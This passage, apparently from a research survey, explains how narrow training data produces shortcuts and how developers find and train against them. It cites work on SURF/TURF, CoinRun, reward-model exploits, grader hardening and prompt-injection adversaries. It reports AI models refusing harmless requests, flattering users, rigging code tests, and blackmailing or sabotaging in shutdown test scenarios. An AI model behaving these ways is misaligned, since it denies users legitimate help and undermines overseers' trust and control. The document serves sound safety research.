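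1. It draws up to five attributes, at random in the first round.
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and draws attributes in proportion to those weights in the next round.

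Suppose the search has kept three prompts. A true-or-false question about science scored 90, a true-or-false question in Russian scored 80, and a science question about cars scored 30. "True or false" has a weight of 170, "science" 120, "Russian" 80 and "cars" 30. The first draw of the next round picks "true or false" 42.5% of the time and "cars" 7.5% of the time, so the search moves towards true-or-false questions. A run lasts up to 20 rounds. Because each run settles on different kinds of prompts, the researchers usually did 15 runs in parallel.

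The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the percentage of 75 prompts, all chosen by the search, that produced the failure.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Contradicting a user who is right | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
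| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

These figures describe failures on prompts found by a search, not failure rates in ordinary use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that the search found 75 harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, which could happen even if the model almost never refuses harmless requests. A low figure could mean that the model is robust or that the search missed the prompts it fails on. Tülu 3's figures may be high partly because the attributes came from its own training prompts.

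When a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and his friend was crying, the model treated the message as a riddle whose answer was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine function for buying vouchers, calling the request dangerous and probably illegal.

Rewording the prompts that SURF finds usually makes models fail only slightly less often. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from a search, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. In most of these tests, the models still failed tens of per cent of the time on average. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts reduced the Claude models' failures considerably but did not eliminate them. The main tests used single messages without a system prompt, so they probably overstate how easily these failures occur in finished products.

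### How TURF traces a failure to its source

Finding the cause requires access to the training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs, but Ai2 does, so Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, and used it on the roughly 940,000 examples that Ai2's Tülu 3 learned to imitate. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each answer. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning.

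Given a bad answer, it works backwards:

1. One judge model describes the answer without knowing what was wrong with it. A second judge, which has the description of the failure, picks the features most responsible.
2. For each of these features, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that those answers belonged to and counts how often each group of prompt features appears.
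4. The feature of the failing prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one case, a user asked for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code, but got a long answer full of code. "Mentions a programming concept" had a count of 847 out of 1,000, while "mentions Python" had 312 and "is in Korean" had 3. In another case, Tülu 3 answered a question about language with code. Formal vocabulary, the suspected trigger, had a count of 831. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those are in a single coding collection.

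A high count suggests that a feature may cause a failure but doesn't prove it. TURF doesn't adjust for how common a feature is across the whole training set, so a feature found in most prompts would get a high count for almost any failure. Murray and colleagues therefore also changed the suspected cue directly while keeping the substance of each question the same.

The first of these tests used LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas. One of Tülu 3's mathematics collections has LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the others. In that collection, 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it invents the library's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

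In the second test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction training exercises, which call for answers like "YES". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, trained on different data, was hardly affected. So a benchmark score can depend partly on whether the questions look like one of the model's training datasets.

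Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. The habits also appeared in the versions of Tülu 3 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, which were all trained to imitate the same examples.

### Removing examples or balancing them

About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training examples come from coconot, a collection that teaches the model to push back against users. Around 250 of them concern inventions that never happened. Asked when James Watt invented the airplane, the model should reply that he didn't. But Tülu 3 learned to deny real inventions too. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't. The strongest evidence that the data causes these failures comes from retraining.

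Murray and colleagues trained new models on altered data and measured how often each one denied a real invention.

- **Fewer false inventions:** Taking out examples that reject a false invention reduced the denials.
- **More real inventions:** Adding questions in the same format about real inventions, with normal answers, also reduced them.
- **No coconot collection:** Leaving out the rest of coconot lowered the general rate of denials, so the invention questions were not the only cause. Examples from different collections had combined to produce the habit.

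The models continued to reject more than 90% of false inventions in all cases, so the cure did not make them gullible.

The second change matters most for the question of breadth, because the added examples brought no new topic or style. They were worded like the existing ones, but the correct response was to accept the invention rather than deny it. A model that always gives the same response gets one set wrong, so to get both right it has to use what it knows about who invented what.

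Balancing works less well when nothing in the prompt determines the right response. More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's examples pose a mathematics problem in two numbered parts, and 93% of the answers to such problems end with "I hope it is correct". The researchers trained models on these examples, varying how many included the sentence. When none of the examples included it, the models never wrote it. When some did, adding examples without the sentence made the models write it less often. The prompts were of the same kind whether or not the answer included the sentence, so the models could learn only how often to use it.

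These experiments covered only the stage in which the model imitates examples. Murray and colleagues did not rerun the later reinforcement learning on the altered data.

### A coin at the end of every level

The best argument for choosing training situations this way comes from an older experiment with a video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

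In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to move right, which had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept running in all 114 trials. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

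An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. The later study *CoinRun* (2023) measured how much this matters. An agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have collected it slightly more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The 100,000 training levels had different layouts, but in all of them running right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further.

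Other ways of varying the coin's position also work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be. This agent, however, kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

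### How many separating levels are enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as "distinguishing" if some policy that is best at the shortcut's goal is not best at the true goal. A level without such a policy can't teach the agent to prefer the true goal, however unfamiliar its layout.

It also follows from the definition that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If scores range from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, a policy that always follows the shortcut scores at most α below the best policy on average. If α is 1%, the gap is at most 0.01, and training that stops that close to the optimum may never correct the policy.

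The researchers found such thresholds in three simple maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

They also tried methods that look for levels where the agent scores far below what is possible and train on those more often, which doesn't require a description of the shortcut. In the game with cheese in the corner, these methods lowered the required share of distinguishing levels from about 10% to 1% or less. The best version worked in all three games even at the smallest share tested, 0.001%, but it needed the highest possible score for every level, which is rarely available outside simple games. When there were no distinguishing levels, the methods could help only if they could create some by editing other levels.

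### Similar tests on language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a similar experiment with multiple-choice mathematics questions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 questions. In one version of the data, the correct answer was always option A. In the other, the questions and options were the same, but the options were shuffled. The researchers then tested all the models on questions with shuffled options.

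When the correct answer was always at A during training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 26% after this training and about 67% after training on shuffled options. The topics, the number of questions and the accuracy of the rewards were the same in both versions, so the difference came from whether the correct answer was always at A. Some larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, but size alone did not predict which models would.

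The models chose A even when they could work out the right answer. In one example, a model calculated that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. The habit also spread to questions outside mathematics. When asked to choose between earning a living by honest work and by killing people, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose killing 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B.

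The researchers then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Some recovered almost fully, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions about other subjects. Shuffling from the beginning seems safer than repairing the model later, though 200 steps is a short repair. Mishra and colleagues compared only fully fixed and fully shuffled positions, so their experiment doesn't show whether varying the position in 2% of examples would have been enough, as it was in CoinRun.

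The table gives examples of the difference between adding topics and separating a rule from a shortcut.

| Shortcut | New example that still rewards the shortcut | New example that penalises it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny every claimed invention | A false claim about a medical invention | A question about a real invention |
| Run to the right | A new layout with the coin at the end | A level with the coin in the middle |
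| Choose option A | A history question with the answer at A | A mathematics question with the answer at C |

Sometimes the training data fits two rules equally well. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 200 examples with two input numbers and one output. The output was always 2 more than the first number and 2 less than the second, as in 10 and 14 giving 12. On new inputs where the two rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, the model added 2 to the first number 65.3% of the time, giving 19, and subtracted 2 from the second 34.7% of the time, giving 3. A single training example with 17 and 5 would show which rule is right, which no number of examples like the original 200 could do.

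The researchers instead stated the right rule and a wrong one in words. They trained the model to give the correct output after the right statement and not to give it after the wrong one. Accuracy rose to at least 96%, even when the test prompts contained neither statement. Adding only the right statement to the training prompts left accuracy between about 37% and 56%. The method could help when a developer can describe the intended rule but can't easily produce examples that isolate it.

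### When a shortcut survives counterexamples

Another experiment by Gao, Zhang and colleagues shows that counterexamples alone may not be enough. They trained a model to choose among five diagnoses for a patient. Some training prompts included an early suggestion, which was wrong in 30% of them, 15 times the share of counterexamples that worked in CoinRun. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 65.8% without a suggestion to 37.0% with a misleading one.

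The likely reason is that the suggestion was still useful in training. In CoinRun, the coin always accounts for the reward, so an agent that has learned to find it gains nothing from also running right. The clinical evidence, however, was enough for only about two-thirds of the diagnoses, so a hint that was right 70% of the time could still improve the score. The hint would have been worthless only if it had been right 20% of the time, which is chance with five options. Training should therefore include enough counterexamples that a cue adds nothing to the proper evidence, and the share needed depends on how good that evidence is.

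Models don't always learn the shortcuts in their data. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with an irrelevant pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one mathematics task, the pattern was that all the correct answers were between 1 and 5. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower when 90% of the examples had the pattern, but in some mathematics tasks it stayed level or rose. The effect depended on the task and the training method, so a developer who finds a suspicious pattern still needs to test whether the model has learned it.

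### Making examples that separate

Reward models can learn from the same kind of contrast. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes two sets of artificial comparisons. For the first, a language model improves a rejected answer or spoils a preferred one, mainly in a single respect that matters. The second set attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. If a reward model still scores one answer higher, it must be responding to something other than how well the answers address the question, and training penalises it for this.

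Consistency training applies a related idea to the policy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own opinion. This made the model less likely to flatter users or comply with disguised harmful requests. The drawback is that some cues matter. A user who objects to an answer may be right, and a model that has learned to ignore objections would miss the correction. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states this limitation in its title. Murray and colleagues' invention questions avoid this problem because they include both cases where pushing back is right and cases where it is wrong.

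Developers can also correct for a known shortcut without retraining the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each question with the cue changed, then took a weighted average of the original model's predictions across the versions. The best variant performed almost as well as models trained on data in which the cue no longer predicted the answer.

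Separating examples work only if the supervisor scores them correctly. CoinRun meets this condition because the game rewards the coin wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that their mazes meet it too, but they warn that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual situations. The reward model described earlier, which favours padding even on short factual questions, is one example.

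## Finding exploits and training against them

Most of the separating examples in the last section came from people who already knew which shortcut they wanted to break. In adversarial training, a developer instead searches for inputs on which the supervisor or the model fails, adds them to the training data with better labels, retrains, and searches the new version for remaining failures.

Searching for exploits helps most with rare failures. In the earlier example, the starting model writes the overrated answer once in 10,000 attempts, so ordinary samples would seldom include it. An adversary trained to find answers that score higher than they deserve could supply hundreds.

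A developer can keep the prompts fixed and search for exploits, which are bad answers that the supervisor overrates, in order to correct the supervisor. The developer can also use a method such as SURF to search for prompts that make the policy behave badly. But if the supervisor approves of the bad behaviour, training on those prompts would reinforce it.

### Letting the policy do the searching

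Ordinary RLHF already includes a weak search for exploits, since the policy discovers them as it trains. A developer can collect ratings of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them and start again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the raters and compared pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions.

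Gaming tended to fall from round to round. Reward models trained on comparisons from every round did far better than those trained only on comparisons from the latest. But the gains shrank after the third round, and a little gaming remained after the fourth in every variant tested. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was safest, because policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early gaming.

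### Searching where two reward models disagree

A dedicated adversary can look for exploits that the policy has not reached yet. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built one called Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂, and trains a language model to write answers that the target likes and the second model dislikes. As long as the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the adversary's reward is

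r₁(x, y) − λ × r₂(x, y)

with λ between 8 and 12. Any other answer earns much less. Suppose λ is 10. An answer that scores 2 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 2 + 30 = 32, while an answer that scores 2 on both earns 2 − 20 = −18.

The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as preferred, without asking a person to rate either. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

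The adversary found different faults in three leading reward models. One model overrated answers that only repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversary's answer was the worse of the pair in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Exploits for one model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't simply reuse a list of exploits found for someone else's model.

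When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against the repaired reward models, the main benefit was that the policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. Their peak quality rose only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the improvement. The procedure took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

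Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to the exploits because they were too similar. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also used relatively few examples, searching for failures by steering a model's word choices as it writes. Adding the examples it found, equal to about 5% of the data, made its reward model more robust to altered answers, though the paper does not claim robustness to every change of style.

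After two rounds, Adv-RM's attack no longer worked. This could mean that few exploits were left, or only that this kind of search could no longer find the remaining ones. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and supervisors adapt to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Adv-RM has a blind spot of this kind built into its formula. Write each reward model's score as true quality q, plus a bias b that both models learned from the same raters, plus an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. The adversary's reward becomes

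(1 − λ)(q + b) + e₁ − λe₂

The bias appears only in a sum with true quality, so the adversary avoids it just as it avoids quality. If raters overvalue padding by 0.3 and λ is 10, padding an answer lowers the adversary's reward by 2.7. The adversary will therefore find errors specific to one reward model and avoid those that both models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss exploits that every reward model overrates.

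### An auditor that scales the reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for exploits using only one reward model, which they freeze. They train an adversary to write answers that the reward model scores highly. At the same time, they train an auditor, a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer deserves its score. The adversary loses reward when the auditor recognises an exploit, which pushes it to find others. They keep training the auditor on exploits it previously missed so that it continues to recognise them.

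Some of the adversary's high-scoring answers are simply good, and the auditor should not learn to reject those. The researchers therefore pick its examples of exploits with a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the adversary's answer outscores the one that raters preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures direction, and is close to 1 if, in the reward model's activations, the adversary's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the adversary's answer 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2 and the adversary's answer looks like a better version of what raters wanted, but if C is 0.1, S is 1.8 and it looks like an exploit. Using G alone worked nearly as well, so direction mattered less than the excess score.

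In the second stage, a fresh policy goes through RLHF with the reward

r(x, y) × A^γ

where A is the auditor's probability and γ is 2 or 3. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model gave both groups an average of about 0.9. The auditor gave the genuine answers an average of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first average would keep 79% of its reward and one at the second only 4%.

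To isolate the effect of the added data, the researchers also retrained the reward model on the exploits their adversary had found and then ran ordinary RLHF, with no auditor. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means rigging the tests or hardcoding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Code gaming (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
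|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on found exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The added exploits account for most of the improvement. They reduced sycophancy by 24.5 points, compared with 31.2 for the auditor, and code gaming by 24.6 points, compared with 38.5. Retraining lowered helpfulness by nearly nine points, while the auditor hardly lowered it. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to the biases that its reward models share.

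They also argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor checks every answer throughout training. This argument is only partly convincing, because the auditor is also frozen during the second stage, so a policy could in principle learn to game it. The researchers expect the auditor to resist this because it was trained against an adversary that tried to evade it. Even so, code gaming became almost five times as common as before RLHF.

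The auditor also inherits some of the raters' mistakes. If raters prefer flattery, a flattering answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way the preferred answer does, so C is high and the filter lets it through. According to the paper, faults in the preference data need other remedies. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which outsiders rarely have.

### Exploits and defences in other domains

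Exploits spread beyond the tasks on which the adversary learned them. In a separate set of runs, training an adversary only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

The defence transferred less evenly, much as reward models had transferred better between some datasets than others. The next table shows how policies behaved when the adversary and auditor had trained on each problem.

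| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

An auditor trained on sycophancy worked almost as well on padding, and vice versa, but detecting code gaming required training on examples of it. Auditors trained on code gaming and tested on either of the other problems, or the reverse, ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

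The last row is the most encouraging result for breadth, because one auditor with examples of all three problems nearly matched each specialist. But its examples were broader in the kinds of exploit they covered, so a developer who broadened only the topics of the prompts and collected only flattering answers would have little reason to expect protection against rewritten tests.

### Repairing a grader one exploit at a time

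The same cycle works when the supervisor is a program. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used one language model to attack the graders of computer tasks and another to repair them. They first moved each grader to a separate sandbox that the model under test could not alter. After every repair, the system checked that known honest solutions still passed and that a fresh model could still solve the task. The attacker then tried again.

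They tested the graders on 102 tasks against a stronger attacker, Claude Opus 5. When the attacker could read the grader's code, it succeeded in 99.3% of attempts on the original graders and 96.1% after the move to a sandbox. Collecting up to 15 exploits and making a single repair lowered this to 83.3%. Alternating attacks and repairs lowered it to 63.1%, because blocking one exploit often left others open and later attacks could find them. A single repair without the checks on honest solutions lowered it to 72.5%, but it also failed more honest work, with 83.0% of ordinary attempts passing, compared with 91.2% after repeated repairs.

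An attacker that could read the grader's code still beat it 63% of the time, so the search had missed a lot. Opus 5's success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1% when it had neither the code nor any hints, which is probably closer to a policy's situation early in training. The attackers were finished models that the researchers had asked to cheat, so the experiment doesn't measure how much gaming a policy would learn from the repaired graders.

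How many exploits a search finds depends heavily on the model doing the searching. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong solution past the tests on 22.4% of 49 programming tasks from a widely used benchmark, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. A developer relying on the older model would have missed at least 17 of the roughly 28 faulty tasks. Zeng and colleagues partly made up for a weaker attacker by letting it read the grader's code during the repairs.

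### Searching over prompts at scale

The largest search over prompts so far was done to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The attacker earned reward when a planted instruction worked, and the defending models, which trained at the same time, earned reward for ignoring the instruction and finishing the user's task. Automatic checks rejected attacks that a real outsider could not have carried out.

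In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Facing many defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to vary them. In controlled runs, defenders trained against an improving attacker also became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Wallace and colleagues note that models quickly overfit to a limited set of attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Adv-RM had the same problem when too many of its exploits were similar.

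OpenAI then used the attacker's discoveries to train GPT-5.6. On one difficult class of attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training against such a strong attacker. The two models differ in many other ways, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to this training. OpenAI also kept some material out of training, including the strongest half of the attacks in its collection and every task in which an agent writes code. In tests on this material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar prompts, but the model was still vulnerable to many attacks.

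This method suits prompt injection because the supervisor can usually check whether an attack worked. The reward for resisting attacks is mostly correct, and the flaw is in the policy.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the failed test

After a search over prompts finds failures, the obvious next step is to train on similar prompts. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test the models had failed, in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that didn't take the unethical option, then measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

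| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The responses mattered more than the prompts. All the responses in the second row avoided the bait, but training on them helped far less than training on responses to the same kind of scenario that explained why the unethical option was wrong. The advice data also shows this. Its responses were rewritten in a final step to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely, and the misalignment rate was 19% without that step.

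Training on scenarios similar to the test did not improve the model on a broader set of automated audits, so it seems to have suppressed the behaviour mainly on similar prompts. The advice data looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. It worked as well as the larger set of scenarios with a twenty-eighth of the text, and gave the best overall result on the audits. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on the test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues add that training against a test makes any remaining misalignment harder to detect.

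Variety did help in one of their experiments. They took existing safety prompts, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts, along with descriptions of tools that were of no use for those requests. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these versions improved the model's behaviour in the test scenarios slightly faster than training on the plain prompts alone. The researchers do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to game a reward in tasks that encourage it.

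A developer without good responses to the discovered prompts might use the model's own answers as labels, as consistency training often does. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven such methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally made reward hacking less common but sycophancy more common.

### Whether the behaviour comes back

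A behaviour that no longer appears in tests may return when the developer trains the model on something else. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a senior researcher had chosen option E. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They counted how often the model switched to the hinted answer on questions it got right without a hint.

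The original model followed hints 26.1% of the time, and the bad training raised this to 70.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hinted questions with sound reasoning and correct answers cut the rate to 5.9%. When the researchers then trained the model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, the rate rose to 11.1%, which was still lower than the original model's.

The paper's own method, PEARL, kept the same prompts but trained the model on a wider range of situations partway through a response. It took responses in which the bad model followed a hint, cut them off at random points, and had the model in training continue from there. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for still reaching the right answer. Ordinary training rarely covers these situations, because a model that has mostly stopped following hints is seldom partway through following one. With PEARL, the rate fell to 2.0% and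 rose only to 4.1% after the unrelated training.

Retraining on 2,000 of the original bad examples brought back more of the behaviour, with rates of 35.5% in the model repaired by fine-tuning and 21.8% in the one repaired by PEARL. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, plain fine-tuning withstood this retraining better than PEARL. The test questions were new, but training and testing used the same four kinds of hint, so the experiment does not show whether either repair would work on an unfamiliar kind.

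PEARL had a clearer advantage when there was no cue to train against. In experiments by He and colleagues, the same model was trained on insecure code until it gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of general questions. Fine-tuning on safety examples lowered this to 3.8%, and PEARL lowered it to 1.0%. After another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate was 14.8% with safety fine-tuning and under 2% with PEARL. These figures come from the eight standard questions that failed to detect conditional misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

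## How to measure prompt coverage

The eight standard questions did not reveal conditional misalignment because none contained the cue that triggered it. The coverage ratios from the theory would let developers find such gaps before they train or test a model, but nobody can calculate them exactly for real text, because almost every prompt is unique. Developers therefore rely on rougher measures, each of which fails to detect some kinds of gap.

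### How many random prompts are enough

Suppose a type of prompt makes up a share p of everything users send. The probability that n random prompts include none of that type is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a type of prompt makes up a share p of all prompts, a random sample of 3/p prompts has about a 5% chance of missing it. For a type with a 2% share, like the easily manipulated users in the therapy experiment, that is 150 prompts. For a type that appears once in 10,000 prompts, it is 30,000.

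A single example is rarely enough to judge how a model treats a type of prompt, and collecting 100 takes a far larger sample.

| Share of use | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one example | Prompts for about 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

The developer also has to recognise the failure. If a model misbehaves on half of the prompts in the 2% group and a judge catches half of those cases, only 0.5% of random prompts lead to a detected failure, so the developer needs about 600 prompts instead of 150. When there are many rare types of prompt, a sample is almost certain to miss some. If users' prompts fall into 1,000 equally common types, a sample of 3,000 will miss about 50 of them, and it takes about 10,000 prompts to have a good chance of including every type.

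Someone reading a sample of training data can easily miss a small group of prompts that matters. Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples include 220 prompts about the model's own identity. Murray and colleagues found that these were enough to make Tülu 3 sometimes claim that its developer, Ai2, had also made other companies' models. By the same formula, a person who read 1,000 random examples would have a 79% chance of seeing none of the 220.

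The formula works only for a random sample. Three thousand messages from 50 people would probably cover fewer types than 3,000 messages that each came from a different person. The formula also requires the developer to name a type and guess its share, which is impossible for a type nobody has thought of.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require a guess about any particular type. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a collaboration between the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, which Good reported in 1953. It estimates how much of future use will belong to types that the sample lacks:

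unseen share ≈ number of types that appear exactly once / n

Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 random user prompts into types and finds that 60 types appear exactly once. About 6% of the prompts that users send next should then belong to types missing from the sample.

The estimate follows from the sampling formula. A type with share p appears exactly once in n + 1 prompts with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n + 1 gives

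sum over types of p(1 − p)ⁿ

Each term is the chance that the next prompt is of a given type, multiplied by the chance that none of the n earlier prompts was of that type. The sum is therefore the expected unseen share after n prompts. *Forking* (2026) applies the same identity to the different ways a text can continue.

A sample of 1,000 gives only a rough answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the true share is within

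1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the estimate. For γ = 0.05, this margin is 16 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 1.6 points with 100,000. The guarantee allows for the worst case, so the error is usually smaller.

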